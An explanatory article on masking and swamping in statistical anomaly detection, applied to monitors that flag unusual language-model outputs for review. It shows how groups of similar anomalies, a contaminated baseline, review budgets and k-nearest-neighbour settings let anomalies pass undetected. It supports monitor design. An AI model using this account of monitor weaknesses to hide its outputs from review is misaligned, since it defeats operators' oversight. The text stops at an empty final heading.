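# Masking among anomalous model outputs in safety monitoring

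## What are masking and swamping, and what does a monitor of model outputs do?

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that looks for observations produced by a different process from the rest of the data. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, and engineers use it to find failing sensors. In AI safety, it is one way to monitor a model after release. A company that runs a language model for millions of users cannot read everything the model writes, so it can use software to pick out unusual outputs and pass them to a person or to a slower, more expensive check.

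A monitor needs a standard of what is usual, which it generally learns from data. Several anomalies in the data can together shift that standard so far that none of them looks unusual, although the monitor would have caught any one of them on its own. Statisticians call this masking. The same shift can make normal observations look unusual, which they call swamping. Both ideas are decades older than language models and come from work on outliers in small sets of measurements.

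### The parts of a monitor

A monitor takes a stream of model outputs and gives each one an anomaly score, a number meant to be higher the less the output resembles normal ones. An output can be a piece of text, an action such as running a command on a computer, or the activations behind either, which are the numbers the model computes internally to produce it. The score can be how improbable a text is under a statistical model of ordinary texts, or how far an output's activations are from the average activations of ordinary outputs. Any such score measures only some of the ways an output can differ from normal ones.

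To decide which scores are high, the designer collects a reference set, the outputs from which the detector learns what is normal. The designer then uses this set to choose a threshold, such as the score that only one in a hundred reference outputs exceeds. The monitor compares each new output's score with the threshold, flags the output for review if its score is higher, and otherwise lets it pass. A test like this, which evaluates each output separately, is called a one-at-a-time test.

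The reference set is often used to compute the scores as well as the threshold, as when it supplies the average activations in the example above. Anomalies in the reference set can therefore distort the scores, the threshold or both. Their presence is called contamination, and their share of the set is the contamination rate, written ε. A trusted set is a reference set that someone has checked in advance and believes to contain only normal outputs. A monitor without a trusted set may have to learn from the same traffic that it scores.

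Here, an anomaly is an output that comes from a different process from the one that produces normal outputs, whether or not it looks unusual. The process might be a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, or a prompt that gets the model past its usual refusals. Fieller (1976), in *Some Problems Related to the Rejection of Outlying Observations*, found that some statisticians used "outlier" for an observation from a different population, while others used it for one that merely strikes the analyst as odd. He used the word only in the first sense. An analyst who tests only the data that look suspicious can no longer rely on the test's stated error rates, because the actual rates then depend on the analyst's judgement, which varies between people and from day to day. Fieller therefore treated tests for outliers as a routine to run on every data set, which is what an automated monitor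 does anyway.

Two numbers describe how well a monitor performs. The false-alarm rate (which statisticians call the type I error rate) is the share of normal outputs that it flags, and the power is the share of anomalies that it flags. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are anomalies, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a power of 60 percent flags 60 anomalies and misses 40. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 normal outputs, so a reviewer has 159 cases to check, and fewer than two in five are anomalies. A higher threshold would leave fewer cases to review, but the monitor would miss more anomalies. With a clean reference set, the designer can fix the false-alarm rate in advance because it depends only on normal outputs. Power is harder to guarantee because it also depends on what the anomalies look like.

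### Masking and swamping as errors

The monitor's verdict and the truth about the output combine in four ways. With the numbers of the example they look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Anomalous output** | Correct detection (60) | Miss (40). It is masking if other anomalies caused it |
| **Normal output** | False alarm (99). It is swamping if anomalies caused it | Correct pass (9,801) |

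Cerioli and Farcomeni, in *Error rates for multivariate outlier detection*, set out the same four cells for statistical tests. They link masking to the number of misses and swamping to the number of false alarms, whatever the cause. This broad usage is common. Berti-Équille, Loh and Dasu, in *A Masking Index for Quantifying Hidden Glitches*, a paper on database errors, use both the broad sense and a narrower one. They first distinguish errors that a method misses because it lacks power from errors that it misses because another error is present. They then define the probability of masking as one minus the power, which includes both kinds of miss. Under that definition, a faint anomaly that a detector misses can count as masked even if it is the only anomaly in the data.

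From here on, masking means, more narrowly, that the detector fails to flag an anomaly because other anomalies are present. *Outliagnostics* (2019), a paper on visualising outliers in scatterplots, defines both masking and swamping by imagining that one outlier is deleted. If a second outlier then stands out for the first time, the deleted one was masking it. If an observation that looked like an outlier now looks normal, the deleted one was swamping it.

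The example also shows how to measure masking. If the monitor would flag 85 of the 100 anomalies when each is the only one present, and the presence of others makes none of them easier to catch, then 15 of the 40 misses are ordinary and the other 25 are masked. Berti-Équille and colleagues define robustness as the power in the presence of other errors divided by the power without them. Here it is 60/85, or about 0.71, and a detector free of masking would have a ratio of 1. Measuring this ratio requires knowing which outputs are anomalies, so that the tester can remove the others and run the detector again. That is easy in a simulation or with anomalies that the tester planted. In live traffic, there is no record of why an anomaly was missed, or even that it was missed.

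Adding a second outlier to a data set can stop a test from finding either one. GraphPad's *The problem of masking*, a help page for statistical software, compares two data sets that differ in a single value. The first contains one obvious outlier and the second contains two. Grubbs' test, a standard test for one outlier, finds the outlier in the first set but finds none in the second, whether the type I error rate is set at 5 percent or 1 percent.

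Berti-Équille and colleagues describe a messier example in which masking and swamping can occur together. Among 20 records of unclaimed Canadian bank accounts, a balance of 107.12 dollars seems to appear a second time without its decimal point, as 10,712 dollars. Next to that figure, balances of 1,675.07 and 1,627.50 dollars no longer seem unusual, though they may well be outliers. Four balances of one cent may start to look wrong, even though they could be genuine.

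The same happens when the standard is a fitted relationship rather than a simple average. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) illustrates this with 200 simulated cases, 20 of them outliers. The outliers pull a classical regression, which predicts some variables from others, so far towards them that they end up close to the fitted relationship and regular cases end up far from it. A robust fit, which a minority of arbitrary values can move only by a limited amount, showed neither effect on the same data.

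*Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) tests a method that looks for influential points, observations whose removal would change a fitted model considerably, by leaving out one observation at a time. In simulations built to produce strong masking, the method found far fewer of these points than a rival method designed to detect groups of them. In simulations built to produce strong swamping, its false-alarm rate, nominally 5 percent, approached 100 percent as the contamination grew more extreme. A monitor with that false-alarm rate would send nearly every output to review. These simulations were deliberately severe, so they show how large the errors can be, but not how often they occur.

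These errors can come from a distorted standard, but also from a test that looks for the wrong number of outliers. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) defines masking as the error that arises when the data contain more outliers than the test allows for, and swamping as the error that arises when they contain fewer. Al-Shiha and Yang (2001) describe the errors in much the same way in *A Multistage Test for Detecting Multiple Outliers in the Normal Case*, and add that masking usually occurs when outliers of similar size form a cluster. This is a problem for a one-at-a-time test, which allows for only one anomaly, because a faulty process may well produce many similar ones.

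### Where the ideas come from

The problem appears clearly in *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools and A Criterion for the Rejection of Outlying Observations* (Pearson and Chandra Sekar, 1936), which examines a rule that William R. Thompson had published the year before. Thompson divided each observation's distance from the sample mean by the sample's standard deviation and rejected the observation if the result passed a limit. Unlike most earlier rules, Thompson's did not require knowing the true standard deviation, which was seldom known in practice. He could also state exactly how often the rule would reject an observation from a sample that had nothing wrong with it.

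Pearson and Chandra Sekar agreed, but objected that controlling false alarms does not make a test good. They drew up five small samples, four of 10 observations and one of 15, each of which appeared by eye to contain outliers. With the limit set to allow one needless rejection in every ten clean samples, Thompson's rule picked out an outlier in only one of the five, the sample with a single stray value. In the other four, which had several, it rejected nothing, because the outliers had inflated the standard deviation against which the rule measured them. Repeating the rule after each rejection might not help, since with such samples the process "may never get started". They argued more broadly that nobody can judge a test without saying what it is supposed to detect, and compared the statistician to a carpenter who can bring only one tool to an unknown job.

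Pearson and Chandra Sekar did not name the effect. The word "masking" was in use by the early 1970s. Tietjen and Moore (1972) put it in quotation marks when they reviewed the problems of existing tests, and Hawkins (1973), in *Repeated testing for outliers*, derived expressions for how much power a test loses to masking. Neither paper establishes who coined the word. By 1976, Fieller was writing of masking as a known problem and citing Pearson and Chandra Sekar for examples.

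"Swamping" has a clearer origin. In his foreword, Fieller lists the identification of swamping among the contents of his thesis, and he presents it as the complement of masking. He was concerned with tests that judge several observations together. If one observation lies very far out, a test of the two most extreme may declare both to be outliers, though only one is. Later authors extended the term to normal observations that look abnormal because anomalies have distorted the standard, and this meaning is the relevant one for a monitor that judges each output separately. Avoiding both masking and swamping has proved hard. Al-Shiha and Yang recount that Rosner proposed a procedure in 1975 that required only an upper limit on the number of outliers, and that other statisticians then showed it tended to declare more outliers than the data contained.

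### Presence, identity and harm

Detecting that a batch of outputs contains an anomaly is different from identifying which outputs are anomalous. Cerioli and Farcomeni test one hypothesis for each observation, that it is normal, and another for the whole data set, that every observation is normal. A procedure can perform well on the whole-data-set test but poorly on individual observations. One procedure they tried begins with a strict test for any outlier and, if it finds one, tests every observation again at a looser level. On simulated data sets with no outliers, each containing 2,000 observations of 50 variables, it raised a false alarm in about 4.5 percent of data sets, close to the intended 5 percent. When 20 of the 2,000 observations were outliers, it wrongly flagged up to about 94 normal observations per data set on average. A stricter procedure wrongly flagged, on average, fewer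 than one observation per ten data sets, but had less power to detect real outliers.

Masking can make a test wrong about both which values are outliers and whether the data contain any. In GraphPad's example, the test identified neither outlier, and a user who concluded that there were none would have been wrong. The answers also depend on the distribution the analyst assumes for ordinary data. Fieller pointed out that an observation may count as an outlier if ordinary values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, but not if they follow one in which extreme values are common.

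An anomaly score does not show whether an output is harmful. NIST, the American standards agency, warns in its statistics handbook against deleting an outlier without careful thought when there is no reason to believe it is an error. Fieller noted that aberrant observations are sometimes what the investigator is looking for. A language model may produce an anomalous but harmless output because a user has written in a rare dialect. Harmful outputs can also come from the model's normal process. If a model's ordinary way of answering medical questions is wrong, a detector that flagged every anomaly and nothing else would miss the bad advice.

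## How do several anomalies hide one another from a test of one output at a time?

Two outliers can hide each other because each one changes the mean and standard deviation that a test uses to judge the other. GraphPad illustrates this with Grubbs' test and two small data sets. The test subtracts the mean from the most extreme value and divides the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their mean. It calculates the mean and standard deviation from all the data, including the value being tested. It then compares the result, Z, with a critical value that depends on the number of observations.

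| | One outlier | Two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 11 | 12 |
| Mean | 60.4 | 68.2 |
| Standard deviation | 33.4 | 41.8 |
| Z of the most extreme value | 2.80 | 2.06 |
| Critical value at the 5 percent level | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Verdict | Outlier | No outlier |

The two means imply that each outlier is 154 and that the ten ordinary values average 51. The ten have a standard deviation of about 13, so each outlier lies about eight standard deviations from their average. Adding the second outlier raises the overall mean, which brings it about 8 percent closer to 154. It also raises the standard deviation of the full sample by 25 percent, which causes most of the fall in Z.

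Even if both outliers had a value of a million, Z would be no higher than 2.14, which is below the critical value. A single outlier among 11 observations can reach a Z of about 3.02.

### The ceiling on an anomaly's score

The same limit applies to data sets of any size. Let a share ε of the reference set be anomalies that all have the same value, at a distance δ from the average of the normal outputs, and let σ be the standard deviation of the normal outputs. The anomalies pull the overall mean towards themselves by εδ, so their own distance from it shrinks to (1 − ε)δ. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, becomes (1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)δ². The first term comes from the scatter of the normal outputs and the second from the gap between the two groups. An anomaly's z-score is its distance from the mean in standard deviations, so its square is

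z² = (1 − ε)δ² / (σ² + εδ²).

As δ grows, σ² stops mattering and δ² cancels. The z-score rises towards the square root of (1 − ε)/ε and never passes it. (In small samples, the usual formula for the standard deviation makes the ceiling slightly lower, which is why it is 2.14 in GraphPad's example and not 2.24.)

| Share of anomalies (ε) | z-score at 5σ | z-score at 10σ | Ceiling at any distance |
|---|---|---|---|
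| 1% | 4.45 | 7.04 | 9.95 |
| 5% | 3.25 | 3.98 | 4.36 |
| 10% | 2.54 | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 1.83 | 1.95 | 2.00 |

A common rule flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Once anomalies at a single value make up 10 percent of the data, this rule flags none of them, however extreme they are. For less extreme anomalies, a smaller share is enough. The rule misses a group five standard deviations from the normal average once its share reaches 6.4 percent, and a group at four standard deviations once its share reaches 4.4 percent. In a large data set, the rule would flag a lone anomaly at either distance.

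The formula applies to outputs in the reference set and to later ones. If a monitor estimates its mean and standard deviation from last week's contaminated traffic, an anomaly of the same kind this week gets the same low score.

Real anomalies will rarely all have exactly the same value. If they vary, the ceiling applies to their average score, so the most extreme may still exceed the threshold while the others stay below it. Anomalies can also mask one another without moving the mean. If half of them lie far above the normal outputs and half equally far below, only the standard deviation grows, and the ceiling is 1/√ε, or 3.16 at 10 percent contamination.

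In any data set, fewer than one value in nine can have a z-score beyond 3 in either direction, because the squared z-scores always average exactly 1. If a fifth of a batch were anomalies, a three-standard-deviation rule computed from that batch would miss at least four in nine of them. These limits apply to the ordinary mean and standard deviation. Robust estimates such as the median can avoid them, though they have drawbacks.

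### More than one dimension

A monitor that scores activations has many numbers for each output. It can combine them with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an output lies from the mean of the reference data, relative to the data's spread in that direction. The covariance matrix gives this spread by recording how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together.

Suppose that the anomalies scatter in the same way as normal outputs but share a common shift, Δ. Let D be the length of that shift in Mahalanobis units computed from normal outputs alone. The anomalies add ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ to the covariance matrix, which stretches the estimated spread along the direction of the shift and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The shift then contributes

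(1 − ε)²D² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)D²)

to an anomaly's squared distance. As D grows, this approaches (1 − ε)/ε, the same ceiling as in one dimension.

The ceiling hides more anomalies when there are many variables, because a normal output's distance grows with the number of variables. With 100 normally distributed variables, the squared distance of a normal output averages 100, and the threshold for a 1 percent false-alarm rate is about 136. At 10 percent contamination, the shift can add at most 9 to an anomaly's squared distance, so even an enormous shift would push only about 3 percent of the anomalies over the threshold. Roughly half of them go undetected once contamination reaches 2.6 percent. With one variable and the same false-alarm rate, an extreme group remains detectable until it makes up about 13 percent of the outputs.

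### How normal outputs come to look abnormal

The simplest form of swamping comes from a shifted mean. A monitor with a fixed tolerance might flag any output more than 3σ from the average of its reference set, where σ is the true standard deviation of normal outputs. If 10 percent of the reference set lies 30σ above the rest, the average moves up by 3σ, and about half of all normal outputs fall outside the tolerance. This is swamping without masking, because the anomalies are still 27σ from the average and the monitor flags them too.

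A distorted covariance matrix can cause both missed anomalies and false alarms. In the example with 100 variables, suppose the anomalies, which make up 10 percent of the outputs, are identical, as they might be if a fault made a model repeat one fixed reply. They increase the estimated variance in the direction of that reply. They add no scatter in any other direction, so the estimated variance there is 10 percent too small and normal outputs look farther from the mean than they are. The false-alarm rate rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent. The squared distance of each anomaly cannot exceed 9, compared with about 110 for the average normal output, so the monitor flags none of the anomalies.

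In regression, anomalies can tilt the fitted relationship. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* describes a simulation of 200 cases in which a regression used ten variables to predict ten others. The 20 outliers all had the same shift, in a direction where regular cases vary very little. Such outliers can look normal on each variable alone while breaking the relationship between the variables. The test flagged a case if its distance from the fitted relationship was above a threshold that about 1 percent of clean cases would exceed under a correct fit.

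With ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, several of the 20 outliers fell below the threshold and many of the 180 regular cases rose above it. The supplement gives no exact counts. The errors came from the tilted fit alone, not from an inflated estimate of the spread, because the test measured distances with the true error covariance, which the experimenters knew from generating the data. A real monitor would also have to estimate the spread, so both distortions could affect its results.

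### Why deleting one case at a time does not help

A test can still miss an anomalous output when that output is left out of the baseline, because other anomalies may remain in it. In GraphPad's second data set, leaving out one outlier leaves 11 values that include the other outlier. Their standard deviation is 33.4, compared with about 13 for the ten ordinary values alone. The outlier being tested therefore scores only 2.7, below the corresponding critical value of 3.7, and the test again finds nothing. In the first data set, which has no second outlier, the same calculation gives a score of 7.6.

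In regression, the standard version of this test is the deletion residual, which divides a case's distance from the fitted line by a measure of spread computed without that case. Atkinson and Riani (2006), in *Distribution Theory and Simulations for Tests of Outliers in Regression*, warn that such methods may fail when there are several outliers, because the least-squares line can lie close to all of them.

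In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 points with a downward trend and added ten points far to the right, about 40 units above where that trend would put them. The ten points changed the slope of the fitted line from −0.99 to 0.52, which left them only about two units from the line, where they hardly stand out from the ordinary points. Removing all ten changes the slope by about 1.5, but removing any one of them changes it by less than 0.01 on average, because the other nine hold the line in place.

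Huang and colleagues then tested methods that estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing its members singly. The ten points these methods selected as most influential were a mixture of outliers and ordinary points. The methods correctly predicted that the slope would stay positive without those points. Huang and colleagues also proved that such methods can miss a group's entire effect. As two neighbouring points move ever farther from the rest, the sum of their single-deletion effects tends to zero, while the effect of deleting both generally does not. A sequential procedure, which deletes a point for good and refits before looking for the next, has different strengths and weaknesses.

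*Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* measures the failure in repeated simulations. Each data set had 100 cases, ten of them influential, and 1,000 predictors. The leave-one-out method, called HIM, tests a case by computing each predictor's correlation with the outcome with and without that case. It scores the case by how much the correlations change. This score is, in effect, the squared gap between the case's own contribution to the correlations and the average contribution of the others. If influential cases move that average towards themselves, the gap narrows for each of them and can widen for a clean case.

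In the masking experiment, the ten influential cases were near-copies of one extreme case, with an extra shift in the outcome. HIM found 4 percent of them at the smallest shift and 50 percent at the largest. The rival method tests each case against many random subsets of half the data, since some subsets may contain few of the other influential cases. With 100 subsets, it found 78 percent at the smallest shift and all of them at the largest. Both methods analysed the same kind of data, so faint signals cannot explain most of HIM's misses.

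In the swamping experiment, HIM found every influential case at every setting, so it would have looked perfect if only its power had been reported. But its false-alarm rate rose from 2 percent at the weakest contamination to 36 percent at a middle setting and 100 percent at the strongest, while the rival method's rate stayed below 2 percent.

A test on real measurements gave a similar result. The experimenters took gene-expression data from 120 animals, removed the cases that each method flagged as influential, and planted ten near-copies of one remaining case. Both methods found all the planted cases, but HIM also flagged 58.5 percent of the unplanted cases, while the other method flagged 0.8 percent. The unplanted cases came from real data, so some may not have been clean, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

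### Anomalies that are one another's neighbours

Some detectors compare each output with the outputs nearest to it, rather than with a mean or a fitted relationship. Neighbouring anomalies can mask one another from these detectors. The best-known such detector is the local outlier factor, which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, designed for data in which some normal groups are dense and others sparse. In such data, a point just outside a dense group can be anomalous even if it is no farther from its neighbours than points in a sparse group are from theirs.

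The method first finds the k nearest neighbours of each point, where the user chooses k. For each neighbour, it takes the distance from the point to that neighbour, or the distance from that neighbour to its own k-th nearest neighbour if that is larger. This smooths out small random differences. The density around the point is one divided by the average of these distances. The local outlier factor is the average density around the neighbours divided by the density around the point. A score near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much higher score marks it as an outlier.

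Suppose that k = 20 and that a tight cluster of 15 anomalies lies 100 units from a large group of normal outputs, in which the distances are about 1. Each anomaly has only 14 companions, so six of its 20 neighbours must be normal outputs. The same is true of its companions, so all the distances used for its density are about 100. The density is therefore about 0.01 around each anomaly and about 1 around each of the six normal outputs. Each anomaly's local outlier factor is (14 × 1 + 6 × 100) / 20, or about 31, so the detector flags the whole cluster.

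If the cluster contains 25 anomalies, each has 24 others near it, so its 20 nearest neighbours are all anomalies, and so are their neighbours. The normal outputs therefore don't affect its score. Breunig and colleagues proved that the score of such a point is close to 1 if the distances within its cluster are similar. If those distances range from 1 to 1.2, the score lies between 0.83 and 1.2, whether the cluster is 100 units from the normal outputs or a million. The score drops abruptly as the cluster grows, since each anomaly in a cluster of 19 would still score about 11.

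The local outlier factor therefore misses a tight, distant cluster once it has more than k members, because each member then has at least k companions. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, list susceptibility to this kind of masking among the design features that can make a detector treat some groups of people unfairly. A simpler detector scores each point by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. According to *CDF Transform-and-Shift* (2018), it can detect an anomalous cluster if k is larger than the number of points in the cluster. If the anomalies are loosely packed, their distances to one another may still be large enough for the simpler detector to flag, whereas the local outlier factor compares them only with equally isolated companions. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2019) illustrates the difference with a cluster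 of anomalies far from the normal points. Of the methods compared, only the local outlier factor tended to classify some of these anomalies as normal.

Masking through neighbours depends on the number of similar anomalies rather than their share of the data, which is what matters for masking through the mean and spread. Twenty-five anomalies among 10,000 outputs make up 0.25 percent of the data. Their z-scores can reach about 20, so a three-standard-deviation rule could catch them easily if they were far enough out, but a local outlier factor with k = 20 would miss them. The number of similar anomalies also grows with traffic. If one output in 10,000 comes from the same fault, a reference set of 10,000 contains about one such output and a set of a million contains about 100, so a value of k that was safe for the smaller set is too low for the larger one.

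When more than k outputs are identical, the distances between them are zero and their density is infinite. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at different positions. The test would then count 25 identical replies as one and detect them again, but this would not help with 25 slightly different versions of the same reply.

Raising k can also cause false alarms. *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) interprets k as the size at which an anomalous cluster becomes an ordinary group. With k = 10, its detector treats a separate group of fewer than ten points as anomalous and a larger one as typical. A monitor with k = 30 could catch the 25 anomalies, but it might also flag 25 harmless replies in a rare dialect, because it cannot distinguish the two groups by distance alone.

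## Which monitors are open to masking, and how much detection do they lose?

Masking can occur only if one output can affect the verdict on another. In every example so far, this happened because the detector calculated its standard from data that contained anomalies. If the designer instead computes the score function and the threshold once, from a clean trusted set, and leaves both unchanged, the verdict on each output depends on that output alone. Masking cannot occur in such a monitor, even if half of its traffic is anomalous. The monitor can still miss anomalies, but only those it would also have missed if they had arrived alone.

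A fixed standard has two drawbacks that lead designers to give it up. Someone has to check the trusted set, which must be large if the threshold is strict. Ordinary traffic also changes as users bring new topics and languages, so a standard from last year may flag many normal outputs today. Learning the standard from current, unchecked traffic avoids both problems but makes masking possible.

### Designs that let outputs affect one another

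Masking arises most directly when a monitor fits its mean or covariance matrix to the same batch of outputs it scores. If a group of identical anomalies makes up a fraction ε of the batch, their squared score cannot exceed (1 − ε)/ε.

A monitor that updates its baseline from recent traffic has a similar weakness, but with a delay. Suppose it flags any output that scores higher than 99 percent of last week's outputs. A fault then begins to affect 2 percent of outputs, and each of these scores higher than every normal output. In the first week, the baseline contains no anomalies, so the monitor flags all the new ones. In the second week, anomalies make up the top 2 percent of the baseline, so the threshold falls halfway through them and the monitor flags only about half of the new ones. To prevent this, reviewers would have to remove the first week's anomalies from the baseline before the monitor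 used it.

Retraining a detector on unlabelled outputs can do more damage, because it can change which outputs look unusual. A detector might score each reply by how improbable it is under a statistical model of ordinary replies. If a fault makes one fixed reply account for 2 percent of the training data, an accurate model gives that reply a probability of about 2 percent. A normal reply of a hundred words is far less probable, because it is one of a vast number of possible replies. The faulty reply then looks more ordinary than almost any normal one, so any threshold that flags it would also flag almost every normal reply.

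But using the batch under test does not always cause masking. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They compared detectors fitted only to trusted examples with detectors that also used the unlabelled test batch. On average, those that used the batch did modestly better.

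One of them fitted one normal distribution to the trusted data and another to the test batch, then compared how well each fit an output. It flagged outputs that fit the batch distribution better than the trusted one. Anomalies pull the batch distribution towards themselves, which strengthens this signal, and they cannot affect the trusted distribution. The two groups of detectors used different scoring rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using the batch. It does show that a monitor need not perform worse when its score for one output depends on the others.

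### Percentile thresholds and review budgets

A review team may have time to read only a limited number of outputs a day, so a monitor may rank the day's outputs and send the team the highest-scoring ones. Masking can then occur even if the score function comes from a clean trusted set, because an output's rank depends on the scores of the others.

Suppose a monitor flags the top 0.1 percent of a million outputs, and 0.5 percent of the outputs are anomalies. It flags 1,000 outputs, but there are 5,000 anomalies, so it misses 4,000 of them even if every anomaly scores higher than every normal output. All 4,000 misses are then due to masking, because the monitor would have flagged any one of these anomalies if it had been the only one. With a less accurate score, some of the flagged outputs are normal and the monitor misses more anomalies. In general, a monitor that flags a share b of all outputs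 has a power of at most b/ε, where ε is the share of outputs that are anomalies.

All 1,000 outputs the reviewers read would be anomalies, so they would soon realise there was a fault, but they would not know which other outputs it had affected. They could not detect the fault from the number of alarms, because this monitor flags 1,000 outputs every day.

With a fixed threshold and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the monitor would flag about 1,000 outputs on a day without anomalies and about 6,000 on the day of the fault. A team that could read only 1,000 would leave most of the 6,000 unread, so masking would still occur during review. But the team would see the jump in alarms and have a list of the unread outputs to review later.

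### Conformal p-values

A monitor can also set its threshold with conformal p-values, which turn any anomaly score into a test with a chosen false-alarm rate. To judge a new output, the monitor compares its score with those of n reference outputs:

p = (1 + number of reference outputs that score at least as high) / (1 + n).

The monitor flags the output if p is no greater than a chosen level α, such as 0.01. If the new output and the references all come from the same normal process, the new output is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top 1 percent is at most 1 percent. This bound holds for any distribution of scores, but it can fail if normal traffic has changed since the designer collected the references.

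*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the references are known to be normal and are separate from the data that trained the detector. New outputs never enter the reference set, so masking cannot occur. Araz and Spannowsky (2026) point out in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* that the p-values are still related to one another because they all depend on the same references. If the sampled references happen to have unusually high scores, every p-value will be too high, even without masking.

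Anomalies in the reference set cause masking. If 4 of 999 clean references score at least as high as a new output, the output's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005, and a monitor with a significance level of 0.01 flags it. If the set also contains ten anomalies with higher scores, the p-value rises to 15/1,010, or about 0.015, and the monitor no longer flags the output.

If a monitor's false-alarm rate is set very low, one anomaly among the references may be enough to cause masking. With 999 references, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.001, so a monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent flags only outputs that score higher than every reference. A single extreme anomaly among the references then masks every less extreme anomaly in the traffic.

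Only the order of the scores matters, so raising the scores of the reference anomalies does not raise the threshold indefinitely, as it can when the threshold is based on a mean and standard deviation. Suppose that anomalies always score higher than normal outputs and that those in the traffic resemble those in the reference set. If the contamination rate ε is greater than the level α, the monitor flags about α/ε of the anomalies, the same limit as for a review budget. For example, it flags one anomaly in five when α is 1 percent and ε is 5 percent. If ε is smaller than α, it flags nearly all of them.

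Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove what contamination does to false alarms. Let the reference set contain n₀ normal outputs and n₁ anomalies. Let Q be the score that an output must exceed to be flagged, and let F₁(Q) be the share of the reference anomalies that score no higher than Q. Their Lemma 2.2 states that, for a new normal output,

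P(p ≤ α) ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − E[F₁(Q)]),

where E denotes the average over possible reference sets.

The proof mostly involves counting. Suppose there are 3,000 references, 90 of them anomalies, and the level is 1 percent. Including the new output, there are 3,001 scores, and about 30 of them can be in the top 1 percent. If 20 of those are anomalies, only ten can be normal outputs. If the new output is normal, it is one of 2,911 normal outputs, so its chance of being among those ten is about 0.34 percent. The monitor therefore raises about a third of the false alarms its designer intended to allow.

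The false-alarm rate falls below α only if E[F₁(Q)] is less than 1 − α, meaning that anomalies are overrepresented among the scores above the threshold. Bashari and colleagues argue that this usually holds if the detector is reasonably accurate and nobody has chosen the anomalies to defeat it. The lemma does not quantify the monitor's loss of power, but a higher threshold lets through more anomalies as well as more normal outputs.

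If the anomalies in the reference set have low scores instead, the false-alarm rate can rise above α, but only slightly. In the worst case, no anomaly scores above the threshold, and the bound becomes α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1). With α at 1 percent and a contamination rate of 5 percent, that is about 1.05 percent. Low scores are more likely if the detector's training data contained similar anomalies, because the detector may have learned to treat them as normal.

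### How much power contaminated references cost

Bashari and colleagues measured the loss of detection on nine data sets. In six of them, the normal outputs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and the anomalies came from another collection. They set the threshold with 3,000 reference images, of which 1, 3 or 5 percent were anomalies. For comparison, they also gave the same detector a reference set without anomalies. They call this version an oracle because a real operator would not know which images to remove. Each result is an average over 100 random splits of the data.

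The table shows power when the anomalies came from TinyImageNet, a collection with a wider range of subjects. The figures for clean references follow from the ratios Bashari and colleagues report.

| Target false-alarm rate | Contamination | Power with contaminated references | Power with clean references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 0.368 | 0.391 |
| 3% | 3% | 0.318 | 0.391 |
| 3% | 5% | 0.290 | 0.405 |
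| 1% | 1% | 0.168 | 0.191 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.133 | 0.198 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.115 | 0.202 |

At the 3 percent target, the detector with clean references found 1.06, 1.23 and 1.40 times as many anomalies as the one with contaminated references. At the 1 percent target, the ratios were 1.14, 1.49 and 1.75. A stricter target increases the loss because anomalies mostly affect the highest reference scores, and a strict threshold depends on only a few of those. With 5 percent contamination and a 1 percent target, a clean reference set nearly doubled the power on average across all six image collections.

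However, masking caused only a minority of the misses. At the 3 percent target and 5 percent contamination, the detector missed 71 of every 100 anomalies. With clean references, it would have caught only 11 or 12 of those. It would still have missed the other 59 or 60 because they looked too much like normal images.

Masking was generally worse for anomalies that the detector could recognise more easily. The largest loss was on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, which look very different from photographs. At the 1 percent target and 5 percent contamination, the detector found about 33 percent of them with clean references but only 13 percent with contaminated ones. The smallest loss, from about 17 percent to 10 percent, was on CIFAR-100, whose photographs closely resemble those in CIFAR-10. An anomaly that the detector recognises easily gets a high score, so it raises the threshold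 more when it is in the reference set. Improving a detector can therefore increase the share of its detections lost to contamination.

The detector's training data had the same contamination rate as the reference set, but this seems to have done little harm in the image experiments. With clean references, power for TinyImageNet at the 3 percent target stayed at about 0.39 to 0.41 as contamination of the training data rose from 1 to 5 percent. The network that extracted the image features had already been trained, and the contaminated data was used only to set a cut-off for unusually large activations. When Bashari and colleagues trained the whole detector on contaminated data from "shuttle", a numerical data set, it became worse at separating anomalies from normal cases.

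Where contamination affects only the threshold, the operator can recover the lost detection by lowering the threshold. With 5 percent contamination, the false-alarm rate in the TinyImageNet experiment was 1.6 percent instead of the target 3 percent. The detector ranked the images as it had without contamination but flagged too few of them. An operator could find this problem by running the monitor on a separate sample of outputs that people had confirmed as normal, and fix it by lowering the threshold until the monitor flagged 3 percent of the sample. Collecting that sample requires some of the checking that the operator hoped to avoid by using unchecked references.

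### Cleaning the reference set

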